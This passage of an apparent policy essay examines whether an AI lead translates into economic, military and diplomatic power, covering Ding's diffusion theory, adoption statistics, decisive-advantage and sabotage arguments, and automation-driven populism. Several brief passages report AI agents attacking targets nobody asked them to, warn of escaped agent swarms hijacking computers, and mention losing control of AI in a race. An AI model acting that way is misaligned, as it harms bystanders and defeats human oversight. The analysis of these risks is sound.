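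Ding thinks the main difference between fast and slow adopters is their supply of people who can do this reorganising. One inventor can design a better engine, but fitting engines to mills, mines and breweries takes thousands of competent engineers. Countries train them by turning a new technology into a standard subject. Mechanisation produced mechanical engineering, electrification produced electrical engineering, and the computer produced computer science. Someone who has learned the standard methods can apply them in any trade. The schools have varied, from evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees.

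In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding concedes that the pace also depends on other factors, including how willing firms are to reorganise and how strongly established interests resist. Ding gives these less attention partly because they are hard to measure. That is reasonable for a historian of technology policy, but it leaves out the part of the process where social stability would matter most.

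If adoption takes decades, a lead in models gives a country little advantage by itself. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to spread through an economy. A rival that starts seven months late, which is about the average lag of Chinese models, will finish at the same time as the leader if it adopts the technology 1.5 per cent faster. If adoption takes only five years, the rival has to be about 13 per cent faster.

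### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding's first case is Britain's industrial revolution, which The Wire China dates to 1760–1840 in its interview with Ding. Leading-sector accounts credit cotton textiles, but Ding credits cheap iron because it made it possible to build machinery for every kind of industry. France and the Netherlands, Britain's main industrial rivals, were slower to adopt iron machines. Coal doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Dutch also had cheap access to it by the time iron machinery took off. Ding argues that Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. In this account, James Watt's genius mattered less than the average skill of the machinists who installed and adapted the new equipment.

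The second case, from 1870 to the First World War, is harder for leading-sector theory to explain. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and its universities trained America's best chemists. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity, and Germany never did. American manufacturers had applied machine tools and interchangeable parts to one product after another, including sewing machines and bicycles. Publicly supported "land-grant" universities trained mechanical engineers all over the country. Even in chemistry, Americans gained more from applying knowledge than from discovering it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other schools taught general processes such as crystallisation as a branch of engineering, and graduates used them in petroleum refining and food preservation.

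Leading-sector theory made a clear prediction about Japan that failed. By the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and one American poll found more concern about Japan than about the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. Japan's total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) reached about 90 per cent of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan made excellent electronics but was slow to use computers in the rest of its economy, particularly in services. It had built a few centres of excellence instead of training software engineers in large numbers, and it admitted few foreigners who could have filled the gap. In the United States, universities were freer to set up new courses, and immigrants added to the supply of programmers.

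Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also held Japan back. Other scholars proposed further explanations in a published discussion of his book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). David Kang, one of them, thinks Japan was too small to match the American economy. By his count, it had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times the American income per head. Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, and that in the early 1990s it reached 85 per cent of American income per head and 71 per cent of total American output.

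Those two percentages must come from different ways of converting yen into dollars, because a country with half the people and 85 per cent of the income per head has an economy about 43 per cent as large. On that measure Kang has a point, since Japan could have computerised as thoroughly as the United States and still had a much smaller economy. Ding's account is better at explaining why Japanese productivity stopped catching up than why Japan didn't become the biggest economic power.

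Kang also blames complacency. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, and Kang calculates that growth of 3 per cent would have made it nearly twice as large by 2019. The same party stayed in power for most of that time without carrying out the reforms the economy needed. Japan failed to adapt even though it was extremely orderly.

Ding supplements the cases with a statistical test on a broader set of countries, using computers as the general-purpose technology. Countries better equipped to train software engineers tended to computerise further, as the theory predicts. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but it does not test whether adoption changes the ranking of great powers. The evidence for that is still a handful of historical cases.

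With so few cases, it is easy to fit a theory to the known winners. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also contributed to the discussion, want Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well, so that nobody can conclude that institutions were good just because the technology spread. Drezner objects that the theory is of little use unless people can tell early which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have begun to measure this, for example by counting how many fields of invention use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. AI would probably pass any such test, so Drezner's objection is weaker for AI than for, say, quantum computing.

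### Who uses AI

Ding expects the United States to lead in adopting AI. One reason is that 159 American universities meet a low quality threshold for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. This count doesn't measure the number of graduates, and it indicates how well a country could adopt AI rather than how much it uses. Another reason is that American companies and universities publish AI research together more often than Chinese ones do. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding adds that China has been slow to adopt earlier information technologies and that regulation and a shortage of skills hold it back. Dan Wang, however, thinks China's effort to put AI to use is better coordinated.

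The best direct comparison comes from programming. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), researchers used a program that recognises AI-written code to check more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers to open-source projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of American contributions in the programming language Python, compared with 12 to 24 per cent in China, Germany, France, India and Russia. A later version of the study puts the American share at 29 per cent and reports that the lead is shrinking.

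The researchers also estimate that AI raised the quarterly output of American developers, measured in code contributions, by 3.6 per cent. If the effect is proportional to use, a country where AI writes 12 per cent of the code gains about 1.5 per cent, and one where it writes 24 per cent gains about 3 per cent. The American lead in use would then have been worth between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent of output in one occupation. This advantage is small, but the measurement is old, and programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, which few could do in 2024.

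The comparison is fairer than most because the researchers applied one method to all six countries. But open-source contributors may not be typical programmers, and Chinese developers who post on an American site may not be typical of developers in China. AI is also unusually easy to adopt in programming, because the work is already on a computer and programmers can try a tool without approval from a body like a hospital board or a union.

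Official surveys cover more of the economy but are hard to compare. In the summer of 2025, a little under a tenth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about a fifth of European firms used AI that year. Europe isn't necessarily ahead, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are most firms, and has no two-week limit. China's internet registry reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population, but this includes use at home as well as at work. None of these surveys can show whether American or Chinese firms use AI more.

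The Chinese government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers six areas, including industry, scientific research and public administration. Targets like these can speed up adoption, but they can also encourage officials to count uses that barely qualify as adoption. Ding told ECIPE that some Chinese hospitals had announced the integration of DeepSeek as a publicity stunt. An American company's claim to have adopted AI is equally weak evidence if it rests on one employee using a chatbot.

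A good survey would measure how far firms have reorganised around AI, much as a survey of electrification might have counted factories with a motor on every machine. Ding cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal which suggests that countries now differ in how far new technology spreads among their firms. It was reaching leading firms in different countries faster than before, but other firms in those countries were falling further behind them. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, likewise reports in *How do new technologies diffuse?* that knowledge crosses borders more easily than it used to, but that countries still differ persistently in how well they reuse it.

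### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

Ding dates the present form of AI to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and convinced researchers that deep learning worked. Given that start date, Ding doubts that AI will make a huge difference to productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first.

People have taken up chatbots much faster than that schedule suggests. In their presentation *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, World Bank researchers Liu and Wang (2025) report that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. They estimate that generative AI had 500 million monthly users in April 2024, equal to about an eighth of the world's workforce. But signing up for a chatbot costs almost nothing and doesn't require an employer to change how it operates, so these figures don't refute Ding.

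AI agents are a more serious challenge to the theory. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent can do some of the equivalent work itself by connecting to a company's records, rewriting old software, and teaching employees how to use the result. The shortage of engineers that held back earlier technologies would then matter less, and so would the American advantage in universities. Wei and Solingen raise a version of this challenge when they ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread.

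How much agents speed up adoption depends on how much of the time goes on work they can't do. Even perfect agents can't reduce the total below that time. Suppose a hospital needs ten months to bring in an AI system, with six months spent on technical work and four on trials, approvals and negotiations with staff. If agents do the technical work in a tenth of the time, the total falls to 4.6 months, so adoption is only about twice as fast. If the technical work had taken nine of the ten months, the total would fall to 1.9 months, and adoption would be about five times as fast.

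Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the human part is the larger one. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, a country that reformed its institutions would get more out of the same AI. Two of them had made the underlying argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

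This argument is strongest for established organisations in regulated fields. A new company has no old routines to change, and it can take customers from competitors that are slow to adapt, as new factories built around electric motors could take business from old ones. Regulation protects existing organisations from that kind of competition in law, medicine and schooling, but mostly not in software and advertising. Some industries are therefore likely to change within a few years, while others take a generation.

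A lead in AI research could also matter before most of the economy has adopted AI. If AI can do AI research, the intelligence explosion described in the previous section requires only a few laboratories to reorganise. That would partly vindicate leading-sector theory, because a single industry would produce the advantage. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does much better on tasks with a checkable answer than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. However, a good deal of AI research has a checkable result, such as a program that runs faster or a model that makes fewer errors. Agents could greatly speed up that part while still writing poor papers. Even if faster research gives a country better AI, the country still has to get people to use it to raise output across the economy.

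### The price of fast adoption

The reorganisation that makes a technology productive also puts people out of work. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host, Jordan Schneider, reads a passage by the historian Elting Morison about the ironworkers who faced the switch to steel in 1857. The new steelmaking converter threatened the customs and ranks that their security depended on, and Morison compares it to "some catapult leveled against a walled town". The switch took decades, even though the technology was ready. Ding remarks that this conflict recurs in every industry a general-purpose technology reaches.

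Speed makes the conflict worse. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 per cent of the people in an occupation retire each year. Suppose AI halves the number of jobs. If this takes 40 years, jobs decline by 1.7 per cent a year, and employers can manage by not replacing everyone who retires. If it takes ten years, the decline is 6.7 per cent a year, and employers have to dismiss people in mid-career. But the faster country gets the extra output 30 years sooner.

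So the faster adopter gains more but also takes the larger shock, which Ding's theory doesn't address. Drezner calls the book "devoid of politics" because it overlooks that adoption creates winners and losers, and that the losers can fight it. In reply, Ding acknowledges part of the difficulty. The benefits of wide adoption are scattered across the population, so no compact group lobbies for it the way a favoured industry lobbies for subsidies. People who expect to lose their jobs, by contrast, know who they are and have often resisted, as British workers did when they broke machines during the industrial revolution.

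Schneider worries that if change comes "too fast", voters or threatened industries will get laws passed to block it, and everyone will end up poorer. A country that adopts AI as fast as possible could then adopt less of it over twenty years than one that goes more slowly and keeps public support. Ding similarly suggests that careful regulation might preserve trust in AI in Europe while accidents destroy it in the United States and China. But going slowly to protect existing arrangements can do harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an example. Governments can also choose which uses of AI to slow, as China has done with some kinds of automation. The best pace for a country depends on how many displaced workers it can move into other jobs each year, and a government that raises that number can adopt AI faster without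 provoking a backlash.

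## How a lead becomes military and diplomatic power

The economic gains from AI take years because millions of people have to change how they work, but military gains might come sooner. A government that could turn its best models directly into superior force might win a rivalry before unemployment or unrest at home weakened the country. This possibility is the strongest reason to think that a technical lead decides the outcome whatever happens inside the leading country.

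### The case for a decisive lead

The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. He argues in *Superintelligence* that whether a lead provides one depends mainly on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, a project six months ahead will finish before its nearest rival starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. The winner of a fast transition could stop every other AI programme by force or threat. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can suppress any challenge to itself.

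In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that a lead in AI will become military and diplomatic power. Its supporters expect AI that can do AI research to put the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The leader could then use that AI to invent new weapons and defences, and they expect it to disarm its rivals cheaply and at little risk. They also assume that the leader will stay in control of its own AI, which many researchers doubt.

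Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

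If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of technology, which equals the coalition's advantage over Iraq. But a lead of seven months, the average American lead over China since 2023, is worth only about six years. For seven months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at about 34 times its normal speed. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" could be decisive, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, when those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond that level. The leader might then win by hacking alone, before it had built new weapons in large numbers.

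The Gulf War also makes technology look somewhat more decisive than it was. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition's crews were much better trained than Iraq's. The victory was one-sided, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years because the coalition had chosen not to march on Baghdad.

### Bargaining from strength

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, use it to build stronger armed forces, and offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing against them. Corr (2025) explains in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* that autocracies would receive the benefits in return for not attacking democracies. AI would then help citizens of the autocracies get round censorship and push for reform. Amodei hoped for an "eternal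 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union had collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

Aschenbrenner suggests offering China a similar deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful uses of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it. China would find this offer hard to trust, because a country strong enough to impose the deal could also break it, and China would have to give up its own programme before finding out whether the United States would keep its promises.

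In 2026, Amodei was more cautious about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that AI companies must slow down because AI had begun to accelerate AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, getting democracies to agree on limits, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify their compliance. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States need not lose its lead by waiting.

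In November's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In this plan, the lead now provides both bargaining power and a margin that lets the leader slow down.

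In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the margin is big enough. Parrack sees the main American advantage as having about nine times China's AI computing power (Dan Wang estimates seven times), which matters more than a few months of research. As AI improves, that computing power can run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if export controls broke down.

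China has not responded as the bargaining plan requires. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay also called on Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. A lead brings bargaining power only if the rival prefers a deal to going on without one. Chinese leaders have little reason to prefer a deal that offers cooperation on safety but holds China back in everything else, unless they fear uncontrolled AI as much as Amodei does.

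### From models to force

Hacking is the quickest way to turn a model into military power, because the model does the work itself on existing computers. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into total control.

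In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His prediction concerns AI that has escaped control, but a government able to direct such a swarm would have a powerful weapon. Military networks would be harder to break into because people watch them closely and their most important parts may not be connected to the internet.

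An advantage in hacking may not last long. According to Ferguson, by June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched Mythos, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for cyberattacks.

A lead of a few months is still useful in hacking because the leader can repair its own systems first. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 50 large organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could look for flaws. It expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. In that time, the leader can attack systems that its rivals don't know are vulnerable while fixing the same flaws in its own. Repair is slow, though, and a defender has to find and fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one.

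AI also helps armed forces find targets and plan operations. In the war with Iran in 2026, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude to analyse data in real time, and the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks press reports "almost certainly exaggerate" how much AI contributed. Commanders can use this help almost immediately because it speeds up forces they already have.

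New weapons and autonomous forces take longer because someone has to build them. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, which would require an industrial boom as well as clever designs. The leader could have both if robots built robot factories, as in the runaway growth Davidson describes, but until then it needs ordinary factories.

### What limits the conversion

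In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. RAND researchers have begun to study this systematically. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) consider how AI could affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. They advise the American military to look for uses of AI that take advantage of mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and subordinates decide how to achieve them.

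This advice doesn't imply an easy win for the country with the best model. If AI makes large numbers of cheap weapons more effective, the country with more factories gains, and China's manufacturing base is a major advantage. A weaker side can also use deception to reduce what a stronger side's sensors can find. The researchers call their assessment preliminary, and they conclude that the United States may have to change important parts of how it fights to get the benefit. Factories similarly had to rearrange their floors to benefit from the electric motor.

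Procurement slows the change further. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, wants the Pentagon to start using new models within 30 days of their public release. That may be possible for software that analysts run on existing computers. But a new missile has to go through design, testing, budgeting and production, and AI can shorten the design stage but does little to speed up the others.

The war with Iran showed how production and geography limit a technically superior force. AI helped American commanders strike many targets quickly, but the strikes used up stocks of some munitions that would take many months to replace. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone attacks. Ferguson writes that by June 2026 the US government had tacitly admitted that it couldn't reopen the strait by force without unacceptable losses. The American advantage in finding targets was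 of limited use against an opponent that only had to make a narrow waterway too dangerous for merchant ships.

Nuclear weapons set the hardest limit on the military power a country can gain from a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them with sensors that locate submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones that sabotage warheads, and thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

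An attacker's first strike and missile defence would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that its rival has 600 warheads. A first strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30, and a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of those lets three through. Few governments would accept the loss of three cities. If both the strike and the defence were 99 per cent effective, the chance of even one warhead getting through would be about 6 per cent. But the country with the AI lead would have to trust these estimates without having tested the whole system in war. It might therefore have overwhelming superiority and still be unable to use it, so long as its rival kept a few hidden missiles.

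### Why a visible lead is dangerous

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to act before that happens. Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks China may be considering "getting its retaliation in first". The obvious target would be Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not have to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over it.

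In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Governments that expect this will hold back, much as fear of nuclear retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

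Whether a rival would really attack depends on two probabilities. Suppose that it expects to lose 100, in some common unit, if the leader gains a decisive advantage, and 30 if the leader retaliates against sabotage. Attacking is worthwhile for the rival only if

(chance that the leader would otherwise succeed) × (chance that sabotage prevents it) × 100 > 30

If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working, the rival should attack only when it thinks the leader is more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage is certain to work, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

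Critics doubt that either chance is high enough. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. They also think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published their own critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Sytsma's simulations give some support to the doubts about sabotage, since even forceful denial usually only delayed a runaway lead once an intelligence explosion had begun.

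The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count or measure than missiles, which each side can count fairly well. Sabotage deters only if both sides know roughly where the threshold is. Otherwise, a leader could cross it without its rivals noticing, or the rivals could attack a project that was never going to succeed.

An attack is still possible. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's argument that a few months' lead will be decisive creates a problem for his plan, because the more convincing it is, the stronger China's reason to attack first. He acknowledges a "big incentive" to disable the leader's data centres before it has built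 better defences, but hopes that a comfortable US lead will persuade China to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan seems to assume China will let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war.

They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. A tight race would make it more likely that one side cuts corners and loses control of its AI, and its lead would then give it no advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse.

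### Control of access

A lead can bring influence without force, because other countries want to use the technology. Anthropic argues that democracies should use their lead in computing power to shape the rules and norms for AI. Testifying for the company before the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that, of the factors that could let China close the gap, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant one the United States can control. Anthropic also refuses to provide its models to companies majority-owned by firms based in China, wherever those companies operate.

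A supplier's leverage depends on what it supplies. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can cut off a customer overnight. Chips keep working after delivery, so a threat to withhold them affects only future purchases. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it for good. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, giving up some leverage over their users but also weakening America's.

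Countries that depend on American AI are trying to reduce the risk. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes how the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own chips, data centres, energy or talent. Segal doubts that most can achieve it if the cost of building models stays enormous, and thinks they might never catch up if AI learns to improve itself. They could still gain some independence without catching up, since a tax office, for example, may prefer a model that is a year behind if no foreign government can switch it off.

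Some allies have leverage over the United States. The American lead in computing power depends on chips from Taiwan and machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so Washington needs their cooperation to enforce its controls. Ferguson questions whether Washington can count on a Dutch company to enforce American sanctions when transatlantic relations are so poor.

Allies also watch how the American government treats its own companies. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using Claude in Iran. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI firms, foreign partners will trust American technology less and adopt it more slowly. Using access to AI as leverage reduces trust in a similar way, because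 other customers will wonder whether they are next.

### Which routes need a stable society

A short cyber campaign needs little public consent. A government can prepare one in secret with a powerful model, a lot of computing power and a few specialists, without first winning an election or recruiting an army. If such a campaign could disarm a rival completely, strikes and protests at home would hardly affect the result. Amadori and colleagues add that a democracy might not remain one after winning, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could use it to seize power.

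If the campaign did not end the contest, a rival that kept some of its hackers or missiles could soon attack power stations and payment systems, and the leading country's citizens would have to put up with the damage. A divided public might press its government to give in sooner. So the leading country can do without social stability only if its lead is large enough to prevent serious retaliation, which nuclear weapons make very hard.

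A long rivalry needs much more public consent, because voters have to keep paying for factories, ships and foreign bases through several changes of government. The United States still had technological superiority when it left Afghanistan in 2021, but it had lost the will to stay. It has also spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, so any large military build-up will compete with other demands on the budget. Bargaining from strength takes similar endurance. China has little reason to give up its own AI programme in return for decades of shared benefits if it expects the next American president to cancel them.

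Even the fastest route depends on years of public consent, because the leading country has to build the computing power first. According to Data Center Watch figures that Ferguson cites, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

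## How disruption and inequality can weaken a leading country

AI could weaken the public consent a long rivalry requires if it takes away people's work or standing faster than the country can offer them something in return. The usual argument is that people who lose their jobs, or can't begin the careers they trained for, also lose status and turn against the parties and institutions they hold responsible. The governments they then elect make erratic policy. The economy grows more slowly, leaving less money and public support for commitments abroad.

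Economists have tested the middle steps of this chain fairly well by studying robots and past populist governments. The evidence for the last step, from trouble at home to weakness abroad, comes mostly from historical examples.

### Why economic change can destabilise a country

Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, applies the argument to AI in The Ideas Letter, starting from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi held that social and political institutions had governed markets for most of history. In the nineteenth century, governments tried to reverse this and let prices determine what happened to labour, land and money. People exposed to sudden losses demanded protection. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement". The resistance could lead to a welfare state or to fascism.

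Germany in the early 1930s shows how economic disruption can destabilize a country. Its currency was tied to gold, and to keep it there during the Depression, German governments cut spending and let wages and prices fall. When people could no longer bear the hardship, the Nazis came to power.

Shapiro expects AI to provoke a similar reaction. It threatens professional and clerical jobs that used to provide security and status, and much of the profit will go to firms that can move it abroad. Because governments struggle to tax such firms, voters turn to measures a state can still enforce at its borders, such as tariffs and immigration controls. The turmoil then weakens the state's ability to compete. Shapiro's main evidence is the Cold War, when Western welfare states kept enough social peace for governments to compete with the Soviet Union for decades. But the Western countries were also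 richer and had more willing allies, so we can't tell from their victory how much the welfare state contributed.

Economic growth may itself be destabilising, even without the unprotected markets that Polanyi blamed. In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), Mancur Olson disputed the belief, then common in Washington, that growth would make poor countries peaceful. He argued that fast growth breaks up the families, classes and guilds that tie people to the social order. People who lose out resent their fall, and those who gain may be discontented too, because they have new money while the old elite keeps the prestige and political power.

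Growth can also make most people poorer for a time. Suppose five workers earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a new technology changes their incomes to 18, 27, 36, 55 and 114. The average rises from 40 to 50, but the median falls from 40 to 36, and three of the five workers earn less than before.

The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay named after Olson's article, judges his argument "at least half right". Some of his evidence was poor, such as the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections. West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 but remained stable, which the essay attributes to clear rules the occupying powers imposed.

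Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, gives institutions a larger role. Cities, schools and mass media raise people's ambitions and bring new groups into politics, a process that Huntington calls social mobilisation. Trouble follows if parties, courts and legislatures develop too slowly to handle the new demands. Huntington summarises the process in three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

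social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Mobility opportunities are chances to get ahead by moving or changing jobs, and institutionalisation is the strength and adaptability of political institutions. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to calculate with them, but the ratios show where AI might do damage. If AI closes off careers, frustrated people have fewer private ways to improve their lives and more reason to turn to politics. A country could stay stable if its institutions grew strong enough to handle the added political participation.

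Huntington was writing mainly about poor countries, and his figures give little support to the idea that growth destabilises rich ones. Across 53 countries in the 1950s, faster growth went with fewer deaths from political violence (a correlation of −0.43). Among 34 poorer countries there was almost no relationship (−0.07). Violence also slows growth, so these correlations don't prove that growth reduces violence, but they are a reason not to apply Olson's warning directly to the United States. However, none of the rich countries in those figures was growing because it had learned to do without workers.

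### From lost work to votes

Robots provide the best evidence on how automation affects voting, because some places and occupations got many more of them than others. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 American counties in the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016. They estimated the increase in robots in each area from its mix of industries. Areas with larger increases swung more strongly to Donald Trump.

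Those areas could have swung for other reasons, such as competition from Chinese imports. The researchers therefore controlled for imports, education, age, race, unemployment and manufacturing jobs, and compared counties within the same state. They also predicted robot use from the industries each area had in 1980, so that recent local shocks wouldn't distort the result. They estimate that each unit of robot exposure raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.3 percentage points. Exposure rose by 0.82 units in the average county, so robots added about 1.1 points of the average 5.9-point swing.

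A vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so a shift of 1.1 points in vote share changes the margin by about 2.1 points. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won all three states, and the election, if robot exposure had hardly increased. But with margins that small, many other factors could also have changed the outcome.

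The evidence that robots caused the swing is good but not conclusive. With the same controls but no prediction from 1980 industries, the estimate is 0.5 points instead of 1.3. When the researchers used European robot adoption to make the prediction, the estimate rose to 6.8 points but was too imprecise to be useful. The preferred figure is right only if, after the controls are applied, an area's industries in 1980 affected its 2016 vote only through robots. But old industrial areas had other reasons to like a candidate who promised to bring factories back.

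Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's vulnerability from their skills, demographic traits, their region's mix of jobs before robots spread, and the pace of robot adoption in their country. To separate the effect of robots from national conditions, they used the pace of adoption in other countries, a method they described in an earlier version of the paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019).

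Three researchers at Bocconi University compared people a quarter of the way up the scale of vulnerability with people three quarters of the way up. The more vulnerable group was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, according to the university. That difference is large relative to the radical right's average support of about 5 per cent. More vulnerable people were also less likely to have a permanent job and less satisfied with democracy. The effect on voting remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status.

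It is odd that people who lose out to machines support these parties, many of which don't promise more generous welfare, and that welfare payments often fail to win these voters back. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) suggests that money replaces only part of what a job provides. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third valued the work for its own sake, 23 per cent the company and sense of community, and 17 per cent the status. The pattern was much the same for high and low earners.

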